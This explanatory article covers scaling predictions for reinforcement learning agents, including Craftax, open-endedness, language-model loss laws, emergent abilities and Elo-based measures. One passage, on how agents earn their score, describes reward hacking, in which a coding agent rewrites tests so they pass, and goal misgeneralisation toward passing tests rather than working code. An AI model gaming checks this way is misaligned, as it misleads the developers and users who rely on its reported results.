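# Scaling reinforcement learning agents with open-ended goals, and predicting how they will behave

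## What these agents are and what a scaling prediction claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and changes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers have used the method on board games, video games and robots, and more recently on language models that browse the web and write code. Larger neural networks, longer training and more varied tasks have tended to produce more capable agents, but they have also made training so expensive that a laboratory may get only one attempt at its largest run. Researchers therefore want to make scaling predictions, which use measurements from small runs to predict the results of a large one. For language models, these predictions work well for one quantity, the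 error in predicting text. For agents, people usually want to predict both how well the agent will do and what it will do to get there.

### Learning by trial

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents a survival game for testing such agents. The game resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, with nine floors of caves, dungeons and monsters. At every step the agent observes the nearby map and its own health, hunger and belongings, then picks one of 43 actions, such as moving, sleeping or making a stone pickaxe. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into a next action. Here it is a neural network that gives each action a probability.

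The agent receives a reward of 1, 3, 5 or 8 the first time it completes each of 65 achievements in a game, depending on the achievement's difficulty. Completing all 65 gives 226. The agent also loses 0.1 for each point of damage and gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers. An episode is one game, which ends when the agent dies or runs out of time, and the return is the total reward in an episode.

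Matthews and colleagues increased the rewards for harder achievements to get agents to enter the dungeons. In early experiments, every achievement was worth 1, and agents that entered the dungeons died so quickly that they learned to avoid them.

Textbooks such as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, write *s* for a state, *a* for an action, *r* for a reward and π for a policy. In that notation the agent's problem, as Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set it out, is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of

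$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1}$$

where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. Researchers usually train on this discounted sum and report the plain one.

At first the policy is close to random. The agent plays a batch of games (up to 4,096 at once in Craftax), and the training algorithm compares the outcome of each action with its earlier estimate. It makes actions that turned out better than estimated slightly more probable and the rest slightly less, and the agent plays again with the updated policy. Nobody tells the agent the right action at any step. A standard test run in Craftax lasts a billion steps, which Matthews and colleagues estimate would take a human more than six years of continuous play. The run can finish in an hour on a single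 graphics card.

Another example is a language model that learns to fix software. The environment is a code repository with a bug report. Each action is text from the model, such as a command to open a file, run a program or change a line. The episode ends when the model submits its change. An automatic checker then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, so the average return is the pass rate. Unlike the Craftax agent, this one starts with a policy that is far from random, because the model has already learned from a great deal of text. It also includes more than the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the loop going. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays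 the same.

The most capable agents are now of this second kind, language models trained with reinforcement learning on many tasks. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the general recipe, in which actions are tool calls and rewards are given for whole tasks or single steps. It lists uses including reasoning with computational tools, operating websites and graphical interfaces, and online shopping. Game agents are well behind, even in games. According to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best agent in the full game averaged 18 percent of the maximum reward. But game agents are cheap enough to train that a researcher can repeat a one-hour run at many sizes, which nobody does with a frontier language model.

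### Two senses of "open-ended"

"Open-ended" can describe the tasks an agent trains on or the goal it pursues, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

An open-ended task space is a very large or growing set of training tasks with no final task. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generate a huge variety of three-dimensional worlds and games for their agents, but the goal in one of those games may be just "hold a purple sphere". The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step at which the goal is satisfied, and the episode stops after 900 steps, or two minutes. Once the agent has the sphere, it only needs to keep holding it. Similarly, each bug in the software example can be completely fixed, even if the supply of bugs grows forever.

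An open-ended goal has no state in which it is finished. Even a single task can have such a goal. For example, a language model could train on the same simulated shop every time, with revenue as its reward, and no amount of revenue would complete the task. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment close to this in a game. The agent played Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of Craftax with 22 achievements, and was rewarded only for exploring, not for achievements. It unlocked more achievements than agents using rival exploration methods. The game was fixed, and the reward did not define a point at which the agent had explored enough.

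Craftax shows how loosely people use the term "open-ended". Its subtitle calls it a benchmark for open-ended reinforcement learning, and it generates a new world for every episode. But its achievements are worth a fixed total of 226 points, and one of the game's designers completed all of them in a single run after roughly five hours of play.

There is a formal definition too, and it fits neither sense exactly. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or the successive policies of an agent in training, and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error on artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts. The system is novel if there is always a less predictable artifact further on:

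$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable to them. A television showing static is not open-ended, because nothing new appears once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. A television that jumps between unrelated channels is also not open-ended, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

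AlphaGo is open-ended by this definition, even though it trained only on Go, a game with fixed rules and a definite end. Its successive policies kept beating human experts in ways the experts had not foreseen but could learn from. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. They count it as open-ended only for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off, so a huge task space doesn't guarantee open-endedness in the formal sense.

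Under the novelty condition, some later policy will always be harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues call such systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". But the error ℓ covers only the features of the artifacts that the observer has chosen to track. A Go player who cannot guess the next version's moves may still guess its win rate fairly well, and scaling laws rely on this difference in predictability.

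### The scaling law for language model loss

The best-established scaling prediction concerns language models before any reinforcement learning. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the law in its usual form, a power law plus a constant:

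$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used. The constant L∞ is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls this the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls along a straight line of slope −α. Researchers extend this line to predict the loss of a larger run, but it may not stay straight. Because the slope differs between set-ups, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model.

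Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a simpler formula with no floor. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.050, and that this held over eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving it takes about a million (2^20) times the compute, so progress is slow but can be planned for.

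The 11 percent is a percentage of the whole loss, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor and so treats all of the loss as reducible. They did write that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts that later work added a constant for the floor because it gave a better fit.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, split the reducible part in two. They trained over 400 models and fitted

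$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the floor. Compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending a tenfold increase mostly on size: 5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training takes smaller and smaller steps. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Then they tested the claim. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it across a large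 range of tasks.

Even this fit had a mistake in it, because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the original fit implied about 70 training tokens per model parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, so their main conclusion still holds.

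When model and data grow in the best proportion, both terms shrink together, with an exponent in compute of αβ/(α+β). This exponent is 0.155 for the original fit and 0.178 for the corrected one, so ten times the compute removes 30 to 34 percent of the reducible loss. The whole loss falls more slowly. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula gives a floor of 1.82 and a reducible part of only 0.16, so removing a third of the reducible part lowers the total by a little under 3 percent. With an exponent of 0.05 on the whole loss, the total would fall by 11 percent. The two teams used different text, so their absolute losses are not comparable, but their predictions for the next tenfold increase in compute still disagree, mostly because only one formula contains a constant. A scaling exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was subtracted from the loss before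 the fit.

### Three predictions that people run together

The claim "We can predict how the larger agent will do" may refer to its score on the training tasks, its score on other tasks, or the behaviour that produces the score. The scaling law for language model loss is the first kind of prediction, because it predicts loss on new text from the same source as the training text. The equivalent for agents would be to predict the mean return on newly generated Craftax worlds, or the pass rate on more bugs of the kind the model trained on.

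A language model's training loss is a good guide to its loss on other text. Kaplan and colleagues also measured loss on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training set, and it improved in step with the training loss, at a roughly constant distance above it. An agent's training score can be a poor guide to its performance even in the same game with the same rules. In one of Matthews and colleagues' experiments, the training method edited Craftax worlds by swapping tiles at random. The agent collected diamonds in more than 30 percent of episodes in the edited worlds and in 7 percent of episodes in ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the edited worlds were simply easier. Whatever the reason, a forecast based on the training score would have been badly wrong about the ordinary worlds.

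Behaviour is even harder to predict, because very different policies can earn the same return. As the Craftax agents improved, some of them defeated fewer zombies, and the highest-scoring agent did worst at defeating them. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the stronger agents having gone underground, where achievements earn more reward and there are no zombies. A forecaster who extended the reward curve could have predicted the score correctly and still expected the agents to defeat more zombies.

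Matthews and colleagues regarded the easier Craftax-Classic as solved, with a standard agent reaching about 90 percent of the maximum return. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent trained for 10 billion steps, ten times as long, achieved almost everything in each episode but collected a diamond in only 35 percent of 10,000 test games. Each of the 22 achievements is worth one point, so an agent that always misses the same two scores about 91 percent, and the score does not show which two it misses.

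How an agent earns its score matters little in a game, but in the software example it determines whether the agent is useful. An agent may reach a pass rate of 80 percent by repairing the code or by rewriting the tests to pass. Rewriting the tests is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve what the designers wanted. Even an agent that only repaired code in training may have learned to pursue passing tests rather than working code, since the two always went together there and its pass rate would have been the same either way. On a project with poor tests, that agent may competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

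## Why an agent's score is harder to extrapolate than a language model's loss

An agent's score on its training tasks is easier to predict than its score on other tasks or its behaviour, but harder to predict than a language model's loss. It is harder mainly because an agent often has to get a long series of steps right to earn its reward, generates its own training data, learns little until some of its attempts succeed, and may get no feedback on a finished attempt except whether it passed. A better measure can remove the part of the difficulty that comes from how researchers measure agents, but not the part that comes from how agents learn.

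### Success can depend on every step

A language model's loss is an average over many tokens, so when the model gets slightly better at predicting some of them, the loss falls slightly. An agent's return often depends on a series of actions. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one mistake ruins the attempt, and the agent gets each step right independently with probability *p*. Its chance of success is *p*²⁰, so raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 raises its success rate from about 1 percent to 36 percent.

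A forecaster who watched agents improve from 0.70 to 0.80 per step would have seen the success rate go from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. On an ordinary chart, those two points give no hint of the 36 percent to come. The logarithm of the success rate is better behaved:

$$\ln P(\text{success}) = 20 \ln p$$

The loss on a single step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the agent's reliability on that step. This loss falls from 0.22 to 0.05 as reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.95. If the loss per step follows a smooth curve, a forecaster can extend that curve and then convert the result into a success rate.

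Return can also rise unevenly because of how a game awards points. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 if it survives to the end of the level. Reaching an average return of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more skill, so the learning curves are uneven. A steep stretch may only mean that points have become easier to get, and a forecaster who mistakes it for faster learning will extend it too far.

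### The agent's data change as it learns

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, but an agent learns from its own attempts, so each change to its policy also changes the data it sees next. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) suggest in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that this link between policy and data may give reinforcement learning different scaling laws from language modelling.

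Because an agent's behavior produces its training data, small differences between agents can grow. Suppose two copies of a Craftax agent differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. Through early luck, one comes to enter the dungeon in 2 percent of its games and the other in 0.5 percent. In the next batch of 4,096 games, the first enters it in about 82 and the second in about 20. The first has four times as much dungeon experience to learn from, so it will probably pull further ahead. Two language models with different seeds read the same documents in a different order, so neither can fall behind in this way. An agent can also collect less data on something it already does well. Zheng and colleagues' Craftax agents, for example, fought less after learning to enter the dungeon.

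Each point on an agent's scaling curve is noisy. Hilton and colleagues chose games with relatively steady learning curves and trained with several seeds, but a lot of variation remained, and they advise against relying on the exact values of their fitted constants. Zheng and colleagues compared model sizes by running every configuration with ten seeds and averaging the middle half of the results, which gives a steadier curve but takes ten times as many training runs.

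Even a well-measured average across runs may poorly predict the result of a single large run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition with different seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one high and one low. As a result, some seeds gave a smooth scaling curve and others a sudden jump. These models were not reinforcement learning agents, so runs can diverge even without the feedback between policy and data.

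If 30 percent of runs score 90 and the rest score 10, the average is 34, which no run scores. A laboratory that can afford only one full-size run needs to know how likely each score is. If it does three small runs first, there is a 34 percent chance that all three will score 10.

### There is little to learn before the first successes

A common way to train a language model agent is to have it attempt the same task many times and then make the actions in the above-average attempts more likely. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, none is above average, so the agent learns nothing from the batch about which actions to prefer.

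If a batch has 16 attempts and each has a 1 percent chance of success, about 15 percent of batches contain at least one success (1 − 0.99^16). The other 85 percent are wasted. With a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt, only about 1.6 percent of batches are useful, and with a 10 percent chance, about 81 percent are.

So two models that start out fairly close can end training far apart. A model that starts with a 0.1 percent success rate may use up its whole training budget and barely improve, while a somewhat larger one that starts at 10 percent learns from most of its batches right away. This difference will affect any measure of the trained agents, including their reliability on each step. If small runs never start improving, their curves are flat, and extending those curves leads to a forecast that the large run will fail too.

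Designers can work around this by starting with a language model that already knows a lot, giving partial credit for progress, or using a curriculum, which begins with easier tasks and moves to harder ones as the agent improves. But a forecast then depends on how well these methods work at the larger scale, and the scaling laws for games provide little evidence about that. In StarPilot, for instance, an agent gets a point for the first enemy it destroys, so it can start learning before it finishes a level. Hilton and colleagues also note that their analysis of how much data a task requires doesn't account for the need for curricula and exploration.

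### A pass or fail carries at most one bit

An agent that learns only whether it passed gets at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode was. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses the consequences of this limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

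Ord compares this with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text and gets new information from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but much of this is predictable from context, and Ord estimates that a token supplies about 3 bits for most of pre-training. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens and then gets a pass or fail receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that episodes for long software tasks last a million tokens or more, which would mean less than a millionth of a bit per token.

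These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that a model may not absorb everything that pre-training offers. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Information also differs in value, since whether an attempt succeeded almost always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment matters very little. Ord still thinks a gap this large must have practical effects. He guesses that reinforcement learning can make a model highly skilled at the tasks it trains on but brings fewer gains elsewhere.

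Inefficiency alone would not make an agent's score hard to extrapolate. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same gain at every level of ability, the curve of score against the logarithm of compute would move four powers of ten to the right and keep its slope, so a forecaster could extend it as before. The slope changes only if the information per unit of compute changes during training.

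Hilton and colleagues found a handicap that mostly shifts the curve. They trained an agent to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label, so that only the latest action mattered. Then they made the algorithm credit earlier actions too, over a horizon of *h* steps. This adds noise, because most of the credited actions had nothing to do with the reward. Their theory gives the noise in each update as roughly

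$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

where Σ is the part that belongs to the task itself and Π the part due to misplaced credit. At *h* = 1 the second part vanishes. For long horizons it dominates and grows in proportion to *h*, so doubling the horizon should roughly double the data the agent needs. The number of labels it took to reach 99 percent accuracy followed this pattern closely, with a worse fit for short horizons and larger models. Longer horizons mostly changed the constant in the scaling law and left the exponent alone. But each digit in this test was independent of the last, which is rarely true of an agent's surroundings.

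The success rate changes the information per episode in a less convenient way. If an agent passes with probability *q*, the outcome carries on average

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. This reaches 1 when the agent passes half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent or 99 percent it is only 0.08, because the result is rarely a surprise. The 20-step task shows how this combines with the other effects:

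| Reliability per step | Success rate | Batches of 16 with both a success and a failure | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 17% | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 87% | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 36% | over 99% | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 96% | 0.68 |

An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.90 receives more than 50 times as much information from each episode as an agent with probability 0.70. The amount falls again as the agent approaches perfect reliability. This alone could produce a learning curve that starts flat, rises steeply and levels off.

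Pre-training also slows down as the text becomes more predictable, so biased outcomes are not obviously a problem for reinforcement learning alone. A curriculum can reduce the problem by replacing tasks the agent has mastered with harder ones to keep the success rate near one half. But the training success rate then no longer shows progress, so a forecaster needs to measure it on a separate, fixed set of tasks.

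An agent's score is harder to extrapolate when episodes get longer during training. Harder tasks tend to need more steps, so each pass or fail covers more of them. Suppose episode length grows in proportion to the number of training updates. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the updates. If the score rises with the logarithm of updates, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with fixed-length episodes. Limiting episode length avoids this, so the slope depends partly on the training recipe.

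### Language model benchmarks jump too

Language models' scores on pass-or-fail tasks can jump even while their loss falls smoothly, so comparing an agent's return with a language model's loss isn't quite fair. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

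"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until their scores rose sharply at about 2×10^22 operations. For LaMDA, another family of models, the rise came at about 10^23, so the threshold for one family did not predict the threshold for the other.

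Another test, Word in Context, measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Later a much larger model, PaLM, beat chance without any major change in design.

Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six of the emergent tasks and found that it had been improving even in small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. They recognised that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers could hide gradual progress. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, which also occurred in tasks where the model only had to choose among a few answers.

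Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of measure was the main explanation. Their arithmetic is the same as in the 20-step task. If a correct answer needs *K* tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{K} = e^{-K \times \text{loss per token}}$$

When a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, a smooth fall in loss can look like a sudden rise in accuracy, especially for long answers. Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems, and the jump became a steady improvement when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two measures. One requires the whole answer to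 match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is the right one.

Small tests made the jumps look sharper. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 1.15 percent of the time, so it has a 56 percent chance of scoring zero on a test with 50 such questions. A test with thousands of questions would clearly show that the model sometimes succeeds. When Schaeffer and his co-authors generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

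Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some of the same researchers soon found a problem that a smoother measure could not fix. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests in five model families. On one science test, the log probability of the correct answer rose dependably with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared the correct answer with the other options, only about 40 percent of the questions showed such a strong trend.

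Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which change as the model grows. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but also raises that of a wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. The larger model predicts the right answer better but gets the question wrong, because it now ranks the wrong option first. Switching to the Brier score, which uses the probabilities instead of just the top choice, did not restore the trend, although the same switch had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper.

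### Where the dispute stands

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to interpret or showed no trend. The result also depended on the set-up. On one test of common sense, the trend reversed direction in one study but was clean in another that used some of the same training data. A different test seemed to show no trend only because the models were too similar in loss.

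A more optimistic result comes from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which reports that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. This claim covers only models scaled up with that ratio held constant.

Another approach uses pre-training loss instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a definition from Du and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Under this definition, abilities can still appear suddenly, and loss is the measure to watch. But loss can also be misleading. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work on machine translation in which loss kept falling while translation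 quality got worse.

Differences in training data explain much of this disagreement. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. Models trained on different data may have the same loss but different abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also conclude that well-chosen measures reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity of benchmark results.

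Their own experiments show that poor tuning can also hide a trend. They trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With only 4 combinations per model size they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings, so a forecaster who has tuned them badly may wrongly conclude that the measure is at fault.

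van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have a method for the hardest case, in which small models score near zero and there is no trend to extend. They make the test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, models with less than about 10^22 operations of training scored next to nothing. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed them the solution with half the words hidden, models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 percent. More help turned out to act much like more compute, so the researchers could fit one formula to both:

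$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

*C* is the logarithm of compute or model size, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *F* is the lowest possible score, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Setting *H* to zero gives the prediction for the real test. In one version, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped by influencing the choice of each token. Using models trained with up to 10^20 operations, this version predicted the 25.9 percent score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law was off by 13 points. Across three mathematics and knowledge tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

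At least some of these jumps can therefore be predicted from information that the plain score leaves out. However, the method needs a worked solution or a stronger model, and van Adrichem and colleagues have so far tried it on question-and-answer tests. They mention long agent tasks and reinforcement learning as future uses.

### What a better measure can fix

An agent's return is closer to a language model's benchmark accuracy than to its loss, so a fair comparison with loss requires an equally smooth measure of the agent. In CoinRun, a game in which every episode earns either 10 points or none, Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes was such a measure. With the best model size for each compute budget, ten times the compute cut this ratio by about 60 percent in the easy version of the game and 67 percent in the hard one. Where no such ratio exists, researchers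 can use Elo scores, which come from comparing agents with one another, or intrinsic performance, which rates an agent by the compute needed to match it.

A better measure therefore largely removes the problem of long chains of steps. Some of it remains because whoever pays for the agent will usually want to know the success rate, and converting the measure back to a success rate magnifies errors. If a forecaster predicts a reliability of 0.95 per step on the 20-step task and the true value is 0.94 or 0.96, the success rate will be 29 or 44 percent instead of the predicted 36 percent.

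The other three problems remain, because they affect what the agent learns and not just how researchers score it. If one run reaches the dungeon by luck and another doesn't, the two agents end up with different skills, whichever scale is used to measure them. Loss tracks ability across language models that learned from the same data, but this doesn't carry over to agents, because no two learn from the same data. An agent that never succeeds in training also misses what it would have learned from success. Giving it hints after training might reveal some hidden ability, but giving them during training would change the run that the forecaster is trying to predict. The amount of information in each attempt still depends on the success rate and episode length, both of which change as the agent improves.

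Even the smooth curve for CoinRun begins only after the agent has become fairly good at the game, because Hilton and colleagues left out the early data, in which the agent succeeded in less than two thirds of its episodes. On a hard task, a small run may never reach that level of success.

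## Fitting and testing a scaling curve in games

To extend an agent's scaling curve, a researcher first has to choose a measure. Mean return, the obvious choice, rises unevenly because of the way games award points, so researchers have used intrinsic performance and Elo scores instead. Intrinsic performance helps in choosing the size of a larger model but doesn't predict how well that model will play. Elo scores can be used to predict that, and in two games the predictions for runs with a hundred times the compute were fairly accurate, although both were too high.

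### Rating agents by compute

Hilton and colleagues start with a family of models of different sizes, all trained in the same way. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute required to train a model of any size in the family to the same return, averaged over random seeds. Suppose reaching a return of 15 in StarPilot takes at least 10^15 operations. Every agent that scores 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, even a badly sized one that used ten times as much compute. If reaching 20 takes at least 1.2×10^15 operations, going from 15 to 20 raises intrinsic performance by only 20 percent.

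With returns converted in this way, the learning curves became regular enough to fit a formula:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{b}{E^{\alpha_E}}$$

*I* is intrinsic performance, *N* is the number of parameters, and *E* is the number of interactions (steps the agent has played). The other letters are constants. The first term on the right is the shortfall from too small a network, and the second is from too little play. Kaplan and colleagues' law for language models has essentially the same form, with loss on the left.

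Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *E*. Making the two terms together as small as possible gives the best size for a budget *C*:

$$N \propto C^{\,1/(1+\alpha_N/\alpha_E)}$$

Hilton and colleagues measured this exponent in three kinds of task. They trained agents on three arcade games from the Procgen collection (StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot), using networks from 1/64 to 8 times the usual size. They also trained agents for up to 82.6 billion interactions on a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and used the digit-labelling task, which is based on the MNIST image collection.

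| Task | Exponent for the best model size | Growth in size for 10 times the compute | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 0.40 to 0.65 | 2.5 to 4.5 times | 4.0 to 2.2 times |
| MNIST | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 6.3 times | 2.2 to 1.6 times |
| Dota 2 | about 0.76 | 5.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Language models | about 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The differences between exponents may not be real, because Hilton and colleagues took snapshots at different points of the same run instead of training separately for each budget. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar method for language models and got an exponent of about 0.73, which Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected to 0.50. More careful measurement might also show that the exponent for agents is about 0.5 everywhere, but Hilton and colleagues regard their results as inconclusive on this.

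They are more confident that the constant in front of the power law varies between domains. The exponents for Dota 2 and the easiest version of the digit task are very similar, yet a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. Except on the digit task, the best models for agents were also smaller than the best language models for the same compute, sometimes by several powers of ten. A researcher who uses the constant from another domain could therefore choose a model that is far too large or too small.

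Running the game also takes compute. When Hilton and colleagues included it, they found that it is usually inefficient to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment. The game then uses most of the compute, and a larger network would learn more from each step while adding little to the total.

Intrinsic performance can't predict a score that no agent has reached. On a chart of intrinsic performance against compute, the best agents lie on a straight line by definition. A run with ten times the compute and a well-chosen model size will have ten times the intrinsic performance, but nobody can convert that into a return until someone has done a run with that much compute.

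The formula can predict how quickly a model of a new size will reach a known score. Hilton and colleagues extended it to an infinitely wide network in the hard version of StarPilot and estimated that such a network would match their largest model's final return with about half the interactions. It would still need 18 million interactions to reach that return of around 20, which a person playing a slowed-down version reaches after a few episodes.

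Predicting new scores required a measure that already followed a simple curve, such as the ratio of failures to successes in CoinRun. Another was TrueSkill in Dota 2, a rating calculated from matches between agents. The curve fitted TrueSkill well except at the highest ratings, perhaps because the family of models used had a maximum attainable rating.

### Elo scores in board games

Elo scores, which chess players also use, work in much the same way as TrueSkill. If agents *i* and *j* have scores *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the expected result for *i*, counting a draw as half a win, is

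$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 400 points to winning 91 percent. Only differences in score matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's score leaves these percentages the same.

Each agent's Elo rating *r* also corresponds to a strength γ, where *r* = 400 log₁₀ γ. An agent's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If strength grows as a power of compute, *C*^α, then Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 400α points for every tenfold increase in compute.

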